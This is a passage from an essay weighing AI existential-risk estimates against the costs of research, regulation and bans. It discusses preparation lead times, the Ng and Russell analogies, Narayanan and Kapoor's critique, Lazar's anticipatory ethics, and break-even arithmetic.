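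We also need a limit on the size of the harm. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) advises that before acting on a small chance of enormous harm, we should have a confident lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the harm, and a survey of other dangers that might score as high. We lack the first for AI, because Freitas-Groff's 0.03% is a low average and the true risk could be lower. We can set the second if we count only people alive today. A 0.024% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 1.9 million expected deaths, which is serious even without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future. Arguments that rely on those trillions are more open to objection. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future to justify asking for a pint.

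### When preparation has to start

A distant threat can need attention now if preparing for it takes a long time. If we start today, the chance of finishing too late is the chance that the threat arrives before we are ready. If preparation takes 13 years, work that starts in 2026 finishes in 2039, and the panel's answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by then. Starting in 2031 instead would raise the chance of being late to about 29%. If preparation took only three years, we could wait until 2036 and still have no more than a 20% chance of being late.

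Thirteen years is an assumption, but a plausible one. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Even if AGI arrives before preparations are finished, it won't necessarily cause extinction. If AGI has a 4% chance of causing extinction, the chance that it arrives before 2039 and causes extinction is 0.8%, and unfinished preparations might still help.

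Two well-known analogies reflect different views of lead time. Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep-learning project, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks us to imagine that a superior alien civilisation tells us it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. We would not ignore that message, even though the arrival was decades away.

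Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars works only if dangerous AI would give us similar notice. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, and nobody has landed there yet, so its first settlers would have generations to plan. A 20% chance of AGI in 13 years makes that much notice much harder to believe in for AI. Russell's comparison assumes too much certainty, because his aliens are definitely coming, are definitely more powerful than we are, and have told us when to expect them. A message with an 80% chance of being genuine and no firm date would be closer to the panel's view. Preparation is also more worthwhile for AI than for Russell's aliens, because AI companies choose what to build and when, while nobody can redesign or postpone the aliens.

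Preparing early can waste effort, since researchers may spend years studying the wrong kind of system. The right mix of long-term and quick measures depends on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts should expect a 13-year plan to finish far too late, and should prefer measures that take months.

### The case against acting on such numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use these figures at all. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and change.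 The people it harmed would be entitled to ask where the risk estimate came from, and an average of figures for mammoths, asteroids and car recalls would hardly be an adequate justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say that is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. Because billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% estimate seems to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of a hundred could have global consequences. They think governments should instead choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

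One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the danger, as they claim. The reader is right that that claim needs its own evidence, and the essay leaves the argument for later.

Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the threat, because wrongly dismissing a real threat to everyone would do so much harm. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts hospitals with courts. An emergency department admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, so as not to send home one who is. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both try to avoid the worse mistake. Paying for research into a danger that turns out to be imaginary is like keeping a healthy patient in overnight, while a needless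 ban is closer to a wrongful conviction. Price can therefore be right about funding research even if his opponents are right about bans.

Fear can also lead to bad laws. A winter 2025 essay in New Humanist magazine warns that frightened legislators may rush, resort to emergency powers, and treat public debate and judicial review as dispensable. Laws passed in a panic tend to stay in force after it ends. The essay cites a 2024 proposal to monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI worldwide. The proposal itself warned that such monitoring could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Carlsmith thinks countries such as the US plausibly did more harm than good by retreating from nuclear power after accidents.

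These drawbacks are real, but doing too little has drawbacks too, and the essay acknowledges that industry lobbying can weaken laws that are needed. Careful, slow legislation is a good safeguard against panic only if there is time for it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the essay's author that people had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long for AI.

Worry about the future might also take attention away from harm that AI is doing today. Price replies that regulators have to deal with both, and that early choices about a technology often limit later ones. But budgets are finite, so the two must compete to some extent. A regulator who assigns ten inspectors to rogue AI can't also use them to check hiring software for bias.

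### Planning for AI that resembles today's

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues, without relying on a probability of doom, that we should try to identify a technology's ethical problems before it arrives and use what we learn to shape it. He thinks this is most useful when progress is fast, inventions may reach the public quickly, possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which one happens.

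He would limit the exercise to the "technological horizon", his term for futures that we can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within it, he asks conditional questions, such as what would follow if AI agents could take over most office work, rather than predicting whether they will. A few technology companies already control the platforms that such agents would use, so he expects capable agents to concentrate power further unless somebody designs against it. People can follow this reasoning without agreeing on how likely such agents are.

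Lazar's precedent is software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Researchers showed early on that careless use would discriminate against minorities, and he credits their warnings with keeping the harm smaller than many feared. That is plausible, but we can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. He also thinks that future harms could be more serious than present ones, and that whether attention to future risks reduces attention to present ones is an empirical question.

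Lazar disagrees with the most confident pessimists. He criticises much of the theory of existential risk for inferring the fate of the world from the technology alone, as if institutions and human choices made no difference. But he thinks AI that transforms every part of society could arrive within a decade, and that it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. If so, we can draw up procedures now and adapt them later, though much of that work will be wasted if the AI comes from something entirely new. His approach gives good reasons to study the dangers of advanced AI and prepare for them, but because it avoids probabilities, we can't use it to decide how much to spend or whether to ban anything.

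### Private dread, research and law

Private fear needs the least evidence to justify it because it restricts nobody else, but it should still depend on a person's age. On the middle estimate, someone who is 60 today faces a risk of at most about 1.6% by 2050, when they would be 84. A ten-year-old would reach that age in 2100 and could face a risk of up to 3.2%. A parent may therefore have more reason to worry for their child than for themselves. But worrying doesn't lower either risk, and even the highest estimate in the table leaves about a 94% chance that AGI won't cause a catastrophe.

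For research and law, we can work out how high the risk has to be before a measure is worth its cost:

break-even risk = cost as a share of the harm / share of the risk removed

Suppose a research programme costs $8 billion and removes 1% of the risk. If we value each life at $1 million, much less than American regulators do, the cost is equivalent to 8,000 lives, or a millionth of the world's population. The programme then breaks even at a risk of 0.01% (one millionth divided by 1%), and all three results for 2100 are higher. It would be worthwhile even for someone who accepts the lowest estimate, provided that it does remove 1% of the risk. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the AI risk researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4% and still thinks it justifies major efforts to understand and reduce the danger.

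Suppose a long ban on advanced AI would halve the risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 80 million people. Those deaths would equal 1% of the world's population, so the ban would break even at a risk of 2%. It would be worthwhile if the risk were 3%, and a terrible mistake if it were 0.02%. Even the 6% estimate supports a ban only if we count a permanent loss of control as a harm comparable to extinction, since the corresponding chance of extinction might be just 1.3%. A ban could also delay large benefits. In the panel's spring survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive.

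Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against a ban, because the case for one depends on a risk estimate that nobody can justify to a sceptic. It is much weaker against laws that require companies to test their models or report incidents, which cost far less and would also help against ordinary accidents. New Humanist's essay suggests that new laws should be limited in scope, open to challenge and reversible, and criticises the European Union's AI Act for having no expiry dates that would force a proper rethink. Legislators could also draft stricter measures now, to use only if the evidence of danger became much stronger.
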